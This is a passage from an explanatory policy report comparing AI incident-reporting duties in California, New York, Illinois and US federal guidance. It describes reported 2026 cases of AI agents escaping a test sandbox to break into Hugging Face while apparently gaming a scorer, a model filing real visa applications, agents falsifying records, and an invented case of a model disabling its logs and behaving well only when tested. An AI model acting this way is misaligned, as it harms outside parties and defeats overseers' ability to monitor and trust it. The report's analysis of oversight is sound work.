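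Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether anyone had filed a report through the state's portal. Snow did not answer yes or no, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold".

He did not say which condition the case had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing the requirements as she understood them: a computing threshold, a spending threshold, injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Neither mentioned deception, the only category under which the break-in could have qualified. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

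Snow's remark also carries less weight because he made it 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence that agents had falsified records. The remark shows how Cal OES saw the case in early August, but it is not a reasoned decision, and the office may have had reasons that Snow did not give.

OpenAI had not taken a public position on the question either. When Bauer-Kahan raised the law's treatment of loss of control, Lindsay, OpenAI's witness, said that he could not definitively classify the incident under the law until the company had finished its investigation. If the incident did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, when it linked its models to the attack, the report would have been due on August 4, six days before Lindsay's testimony.

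Cal OES later defended the narrow duty. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, and an agency with limited staff has good reason not to want reports of minor incidents such as stolen laptops. But it doesn't answer the critics' complaint that prompted it, which was about the much smaller class of events in which a developer's own models escape a test and attack another company.

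SB 53's incident reporting rules can only partly evolve with the technology, although Snow also told the committees that the act can do so and a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom later made a similar point. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. Only the legislature can add a new kind of critical safety incident.

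Bauer-Kahan said that SB 53 left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing a billion dollars in damage. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all, but she did not name a company or a missed report. The two criticisms are in tension, because if the definition is as narrow as she believes, the state might receive no incident reports even if every company complied.

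Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report could at least show whether any developer has reported an incident.

Members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report a critical safety incident through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A company in Hugging Face's position could use it, but the incident would have to meet the same definition, and the company would know far less than the developer about what the model had done. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

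### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

Cal OES treated the break-in as outside the reporting duty, but Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into it. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

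Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. The lawsuit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI may yet defeat these allegations.

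None of those accusations requires the state to prove that OpenAI missed a report. A public nuisance claim does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, and SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. The Attorney General can also act under SB 53 itself if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A developer that did not have to report an incident in testing could therefore still face a penalty for how it managed the risk or described it to the public.

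## What do New York and Illinois require, and what did earlier, broader bills cover?

New York's and Illinois's laws copy California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, when a developer may have to start notifying three states about the same few kinds of event. The new laws set a shorter reporting deadline than California's but don't cover more incidents. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills that would have covered many more.

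### Two laws that start in January

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, applies to frontier developers and uses the same computing threshold as California. A developer must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that the incident occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it did.

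Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred. They must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life and exempt incident reports from public records law. They fine only large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first anonymised summaries are due in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

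Neither duty depends on a model's release. As in California, the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. But New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". An unreleased model usually isn't deployed, so the act would usually cover it only if someone is developing or running it at least partly in New York. A developer with a few researchers there would probably meet that condition, but one that builds and tests a model entirely in California might have no duty to report incidents to New York until release. Illinois's incident duty has no such limit, although a court might still look for some connection with the state.

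Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks, not the separate section on incident reports. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor checking compliance with it could find an incident that the developer never reported.

### What the shorter deadline changes

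California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the period can begin earlier, because a company can have enough facts for a reasonable belief before anyone there has connected them. If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable under these laws, the report would have been due by July 23 at the latest, three days after OpenAI linked its models to the attack, rather than on August 4 as in California. A regulator could also have argued that the period began before July 20, since OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem in May and June. The new laws don't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

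Neither act addresses events that happened before it took effect, so it is unclear whether a developer that finds a 2026 incident in 2027 must report it.

The deadline matters only if the event is reportable. Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, so their doubts about whether the break-in qualified under California's law also apply to New York's and Illinois's laws.

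### New York's power to make rules

Unlike Cal OES, New York's office may adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. It could therefore require a follow-up report on the warning signs staff had seen and how they found the problem. It is less certain whether the office could also require reports of events outside the statutory definition, such as a sandbox escape that hurt nobody. The power is broadly worded, but a developer would object that the office can't use a rule to restore what the legislature removed.

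The office was still setting up in autumn 2026. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On November 10 the office opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. It is unclear whether the office has proposed any rule on incidents or unreleased models. The registration duty does cover unreleased models, because it applies to any large developer that develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

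The office may also pass incident reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports confidentially with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Two broader definitions

New York's legislature passed a different RAISE Act in June 2025. It required developers to report a "safety incident", which the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises as either a known case of critical harm or one of four events:

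- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, unauthorised access, accidental release or escape of the model's weights
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls"
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

None of the four had to hurt anyone, but each had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by crimes an AI model commits largely on its own.

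New York's list closely resembles the four kinds of event in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the legislature passed that August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's attorney general. Unlike New York's law, it counted unauthorised use only if that use caused or materially enabled critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight.

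| | Laws now enacted in the three states | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts without being asked | Only if it deceives its developer or the event causes serious harm | Covered | Covered |
| Someone steals the weights | Only if death or injury results | Covered | Covered |
| Controls fail | Only if the model deceives its developer or the event causes serious harm | Covered if the failure is critical | Covered if the failure is critical |
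| Link to large-scale harm | For deception, conduct that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk | An event that demonstrably increases the risk |

As the bottom row shows, New York's older version required an incident to be evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought, while SB 1047 required it to increase the risk. New York's wording better suits a case where a model escapes its sandbox but staff shut it down within a minute, before it can do anything. Such an escape hardly makes a catastrophe more likely, but it could be good evidence that the developer's next model will be hard to contain.

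The old and new definitions differ most clearly on theft. Either older bill would probably have required a developer to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, because a thief who can remove a frontier model's safeguards increases the risk of harm.

The older bills would not have covered every incident. The Anthropic model that filed visa applications on a live government website did so without being asked, but 20 incomplete forms are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. The older bills were also narrower than today's laws in one respect. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from such a model, whereas the enacted laws have no cost threshold.

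### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident because there were several ways to trigger it. The bill's text mostly supports his claim, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in vindicating the bill.

The break-in fits two of the four kinds of event: behavior that no user requested, and critical failure of a technical control. OpenAI had asked its models to exploit software flaws inside a closed environment, but they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which nobody had requested. OpenAI could argue that the models were still working on the task it had set, and that SB 1047 did not define a "user" or say whether a company testing its own model is one. That argument seems weak, and even if it succeeded,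 the second kind of event would still apply. The sandbox was a technical control, and its failure would be hard to call anything but critical, because it let agents reach the internet and enter another company's systems.

The condition on risk is more open to dispute, but the incident probably met it. OpenAI could argue that the incident never brought $500 million in damage any closer, because the damage was modest and, according to the outside reviewers, the agents were mainly trying to trick an automated scorer. But hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills were operating in another company's systems without OpenAI's knowledge, which surely made a very costly accident more likely than if the sandbox had contained them. SB 1047 also required only that the increase in risk be demonstrable, while SB 53 requires that it be material as well. Wiener is therefore probably right, assuming that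 the models met the bill's computing and cost thresholds. The case would have been even easier to make under the 2025 RAISE Act, because an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish is good evidence of what such models can do.

Coverage alone would have achieved little in July. If the deadline had been counted from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to tell the attorney general about an attack it announced publicly on July 21. An earlier report would have been more useful. On July 5, OpenAI's investigators found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If those signs were enough for a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the main intrusion began. OpenAI would have answered that its leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and a court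 might have agreed. Even a timely report would have helped only if someone in the attorney general's office had understood it and acted within three days.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a supporter of SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill could also have led to mandatory audits and to measures that prevent such losses of control. The bill would have regulated ordinary internal use directly by barring a developer from using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if that use posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, which this ban did not cover. The bill's more general duty to take reasonable care did apply during evaluations, though it is unclear whether it would have led OpenAI to build a better sandbox.

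### Why the definitions became narrower

The recorded objections to SB 1047 were mostly to the bill as a whole. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", some technology executives called them science fiction, and OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. SB 1047 also required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down, so the incident duty failed along with much heavier obligations. When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, he praised it for keeping California ahead on innovation while adding safeguards. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the bill's backers accepted changes to meet opponents' concerns, including limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

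In New York, Hochul objected that the 2025 bill regulated large models "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, and that Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the broad version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. In March 2026, she signed amendments that repealed the broad version.

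The final law is a mixture because it was a compromise. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported that Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger, but the list of reportable events, which for incidents in testing matters far more than the deadline, came from California.

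Hochul also wanted uniformity, saying the law would create a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Governor JB Pritzker also cited federal inaction when he signed the Illinois bill in July 2026. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

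The claim that the dangers were hypothetical has become less convincing. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is stronger, because an AI agent takes many small steps that nobody specifically requested, and a developer could struggle to decide which of them show an increased risk of critical harm. Requiring death or injury makes three of the four current categories clearer, but the deception category is at least as vague as anything it replaced, and it is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. Uniformity spares companies from applying three different definitions, but it also extended the terms of California's compromise to two more states.

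Some participants have since changed their positions. OpenAI has called for strengthening SB 53, and Bores told Mission Local that vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake. But Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, both members of Congress, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that regulation should come from the federal government instead.

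## What must developers tell governments about internal use when nothing has gone wrong?

Large frontier developers must regularly send California a summary of the risks they have found in their own use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois will require the same from January 1, 2027. A developer files an incident report only if someone notices an event and decides that it meets the legal definition, but summaries are due on a schedule. Officials could therefore learn from them about problems that the narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out, such as a model that switches off its own logs. Developers largely decide whether to include such problems, because the laws set almost no requirements for what a summary must contain.

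### The duty in three states

Under SB 53, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, that the act's fines also apply to a large developer that fails to send a compliant summary.

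The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly copied most of this wording, but gave the state more say over the schedule.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summary | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency |
| Who sets a schedule other than three months | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, apparently only if the agency agrees |
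| Power to pass summaries to other government bodies | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models in internal use, but amendments replaced this with a requirement for confidential summaries.

### What if a developer makes no assessment?

Read literally, a duty to summarise "any assessment" doesn't apply to a developer that hasn't made one. It also requires a careful developer to disclose more than a careless one, a small example of the wider worry that reporting duties discourage testing.

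Another part of each law narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises an assessment before each major internal rollout must carry it out and then summarise it.

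Delaney and colleagues point out, however, that California and New York set no minimum standard for the plan. A developer could promise one assessment a year and refer to it in four successive summaries. New York asks for a framework that describes the developer's methods "in detail", which should make a vague promise harder to defend. In Illinois, the framework duty starts only in 2028, a year after the duty to send summaries, although developers covered by California's law will already have frameworks.

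Illinois has a stronger check on accuracy. Its annual audits, which also start in 2028, cover the section of the act that contains the summary duty. The auditor can see whatever material is reasonably necessary, so it could compare a summary with the underlying assessment.

A different Illinois bill would have closed the gap. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required a developer to produce and publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, so a developer that had assessed nothing would have broken the law.

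None of the three enacted laws defines "internal use", so it is also unclear whether a summary must cover testing. A developer could take the phrase to mean employees' use of a model at work and leave out cyber tests, during which most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to disclose more. Before placing a model on the market, they must give the European AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Delaney and colleagues note that this report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable.

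OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter. Meta has declined and must show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. The first report on a model may still come long after its internal use began. Whether a developer must report anything about a model it never sells depends on when EU duties begin.

### A fuller standard for the summaries

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to give developers one format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It deliberately goes beyond the legal minimum. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

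The guide covers two threats. One is *autonomous AI misbehaviour*, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The other is an *insider threat*, in which an employee or contractor with privileged access misuses, steals or tampers with a model, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, the theft of model weights, or a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack. For each threat, the developer assesses the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

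| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Scores on coding and research tasks; ability to hide its reasoning or recognise a test | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved; past misbehaviour | Its permissions; how often monitoring catches planted sabotage |
| An insider misuses the model | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do | Staff vetting; breaches of security rules | Who can use versions without safeguards; records of their use |

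The guide asks for evidence on all three factors because an argument based on any one of them has a weakness. An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm will fail as models improve. An argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that may have unknown flaws, so the developer should keep testing those controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes behave well only while being tested.

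Developers need to report on a model if it is riskier than anything they have released. It may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. If a new model or a serious, unforeseen incident undermines the safety case, developers should send an update within 14 days. Quarterly reports are a backstop for small changes that add up to a large one.

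For pre-release incidents, the most useful part of a report would be its list of observed misbehaviour. Delaney and colleagues want the threshold for this list to be "deliberately low", so that it includes unauthorised actions that did little harm. The list would have included the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026. A report covering April to June would have been due around the start of July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have helped only if the people writing it had heard what the team saw.

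The guide leaves out ordinary errors, in which a model fails at a task without pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. It is hard to say whether the Anthropic model made such an error or misbehaved when it submitted real visa applications after a practice form failed to load.

Another problem is that the guide's standard for acceptable risk loosens as public models become more dangerous. A developer need only argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This comparison isolates the effect of internal use, but once several companies sell models that can break into corporate networks, an internal model with the same skill adds little risk by this measure, even if it has access to far more sensitive systems than a customer's copy. The guide does count wider access as an added risk, but a developer would have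 to judge how much weight to give it.

### An invented entry

Take the earlier invented case, in which staff discover on March 3 that their company's newest model has switched off its logs. The part of the next quarterly report on model misbehaviour might read like this:

> Our newest model is unreleased and more capable than any we sell. About 400 employees use it to write and review code. We assessed whether it has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. On means, the model completed 70% of a sample of tasks from our own codebase, compared with 45% for our best public model, so we no longer argue that it is too weak to cause serious harm. On motive, we staged 200 chances for the model to break rules unobserved, and it took none of them. During ordinary work, however, it switched off a logging system without telling the engineer, and we lost nine hours of records. On opportunity,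 the model can change code but cannot reach the servers that hold its weights. Our monitoring caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage, and on March 5 we removed the model's access to logging settings. We still consider the risk of a catastrophe low, but we are less confident than we were in December. The strongest counterargument is that the model may recognise our tests, since it behaved well in every staged test and badly in real work.

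An official who read this could ask what the model did during the missing nine hours, or why four planted acts of sabotage got through. The counterargument is there because Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the best case against their own conclusions. Under their 14-day rule, the state might also have received most of this information by March 17, since the episode weakened the company's earlier argument about motive.

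The same company could try to meet its duty under SB 53 with one sentence: "We assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of our models and judged it low." The law doesn't specify how much more detail a summary needs. The company could leave out the logging episode, because a gap in the records is not in itself a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The state could seek a penalty for a misleading summary, but it would first have to find out what the company had omitted.

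### Who may see a summary

All three states exempt the summaries from public records law and restrict access within the agencies that receive them. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a company watches its staff would help a disloyal employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put the material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They also advise companies to consider, before publishing a summary, that a misbehaving model might read it.

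But secrecy means that outsiders can't compare what a company tells the state with what it tells the public, so only officials can check the summaries. California, New York and Illinois each require officials to review developers' incident reports, but don't require them to review the summaries. Even an agency that reads the summaries carefully may lack the expertise to judge an argument about a model's motives. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their framework's value depends on regulators' ability to assess what they receive.

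Limits on sharing could make that shortage of expertise worse. California's law lets officials share incident reports and certain whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention the summaries. It also requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to personnel with a "specific need to know". Cal OES might argue that a federal expert has such a need, but their omission from the sharing provision suggests otherwise. Illinois's law has a similar omission.

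New York's office may send summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The summaries remain exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law after the office shares them. A developer that falls under all three laws will probably send much the same text to each state, so from 2027 New York may be able to share information that California cannot. Sharing through New York would not cover a model developed and used entirely outside the state.

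### Why use a schedule instead of a release date?

METR has argued since January 2025 that developers should manage risk throughout a model's development instead of relying mainly on checks before release. Its *Frontier Risk Report* therefore assessed each company's internal use as a whole, and METR intended to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of when the companies released models. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments by outsiders.

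Periodic reviews have practical advantages over reviews tied to a release. Every extra week of evaluation before a launch delays the product, so the company has a reason to hurry the evaluators. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, and the EU Code recommends at least 20 business days. Periodic reviews don't delay a launch, and evaluators can return to unanswered questions in the next round. They also cover models that the company never releases.

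However, a company could start using a far more capable model the day after it files a report, and officials might not know for three months. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day update would shorten that delay, but the state laws mention only "written updates, as appropriate", and California's wording may refer just to updates to the schedule.

METR's experience also suggests why a voluntary system is not enough. METR allowed companies to withdraw silently, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions because it depends on good relations with them. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A legal duty at least makes silence a violation, though only Illinois also requires an outside audit.

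METR has since proposed a more detailed programme in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It would also assess whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

### What developers have submitted and published

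It is unclear how many summaries California has received. Cal OES's page on the law explains how to submit one but gives no count. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer on the three-month schedule would have had to submit about three by October. The annual public-sector report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers incidents, not summaries. New York's and Illinois's annual reports may include anything the agencies consider relevant to frontier model safety, so they could give legislators a first general picture of what the summaries contain.

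Anthropic has published the most detailed relevant documents, including risk reports in February and August 2026. A useful summary would disclose weaknesses like the one Delaney and colleagues cite from the February report, where Anthropic admitted that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved.

The August report shows how much a short summary could leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Both organisations would have considered a one-sentence summary that called the risk low accurate, but it would have omitted their disagreement about the threshold. METR published its review on November 5, nearly four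 months after the date the assessment covered.

Access for outside reviewers varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A confidential report to a government could include such evidence, but none of the three state laws requires a developer to send more than a summary.

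## What does the US federal government ask for?

No federal law requires frontier developers in general to tell the government when a model behaves dangerously in testing or internal use. In autumn 2026, federal officials told developers to report such incidents immediately, published voluntary guidance, and collected promises from six companies, but announced no penalty for failing to report. A 2023 executive order came closest to creating a binding federal duty, but it lasted less than 15 months.

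### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a very large model. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies.

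Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find its flaws. These included tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

The duty began with training, so it would have covered a prototype that a company never meant to release, but it was not written for incidents. If the order had still been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report its models' results in hacking tests. It is less clear whether a break-in at another company during such a test would have counted as a "result", and the order set no deadline for reporting one.

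The Commerce Department began demanding information in early 2024 and in September proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished that rule when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Critics had argued that a law about defence supplies was a poor basis for routine oversight of commercial software, but no court had ruled on the question before the revocation.

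### The October statement

The White House's new AI task force said on October 9, 2026, that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The statement followed the summer's break-ins and came when Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

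Its leaders also warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Neither account mentions a statute that supports the demand. A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. That would take an act of Congress, or a rule or order issued under an existing act, as Biden's order was. On the public evidence, the October statement does not bind developers, despite its mandatory wording.

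Companies still have reasons to take it seriously. The Force's leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael. The Pentagon could make incident reports a condition of its contracts, and the commission can sue a company that deceives its customers. But a contract covers only the company that signs it, and a deception case requires a misleading statement or omission. A developer that fixed a sandbox escape without reporting it might face no action from either agency if it had no federal contract and had made no claims that the escape contradicted.

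### Emil Michael's reporting process

The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and assigned Michael to build a reporting system. Stan says the system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and other issues. That is a much wider range of events than the state laws cover. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan, so the system may be no more binding than the statement.

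The Force also adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

The next reported discussion, on November 12, shifted the emphasis from warnings to encouragement. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site, reports that officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), drawing on Reuters, instead says the discussion was about developer standards and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

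A developer that reports a break-in by its own model may be admitting fault, unlike a bank that reports being the victim of an attack. If the relief covers only operators of critical services, it gives developers no new reason to report incidents. Even if it covers developers, advice to federal agencies doesn't stop a state attorney general from suing, as California's has done.

Emergent adds that Michael was still discussing reporting protocols with AI companies at that meeting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that, at the end of November, companies still decided for themselves how, when and what to report.

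### What counts as a control incident

The most detailed federal text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on October 16 by NIST (the federal standards agency), the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies had begun work on the subject before the summer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents.

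The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that breaches its operator's rules or safeguards. Those rules or safeguards must define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The actions may happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. If an agent obeys a command that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's conduct as the primary cause of a control incident.

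They also define a "near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition doesn't require injury, deception or a minimum amount of damage, so it covers many events that California's law leaves out. The table compares how the two apply to some real cases and to two of the invented cases from earlier sections.

| Event before release | Critical safety incident in California? | Control incident under the federal practices? |
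|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| A model breaks into a real company because of a misconfigured test, as in Anthropic's cases | Not unless it deceives its developer or causes serious harm | Probably |
| A model files visa applications on a live website | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| An agent tries to get around its network restrictions and fails | Almost certainly not | At least a near-miss |
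| A model switches off its own logs to save time | Probably not | Probably |
| A contractor steals the weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, but it is a cybersecurity incident |

The misconfigured tests are a borderline case, because Anthropic had told its model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the agencies count breaches of implicit limits as well as explicit ones, and their examples include exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error".

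The definition excludes stolen weights because the agencies classify control incidents by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a computer system or its data. Some events, including the Hugging Face break-in, are both.

The word "significant" leaves developers much discretion. The agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. The NSA's press release (2026) also describes control incidents more narrowly than the document does, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release could leave out a case in which a model switched off internal logs, although the document would probably include it.

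### The ten practices, step by step

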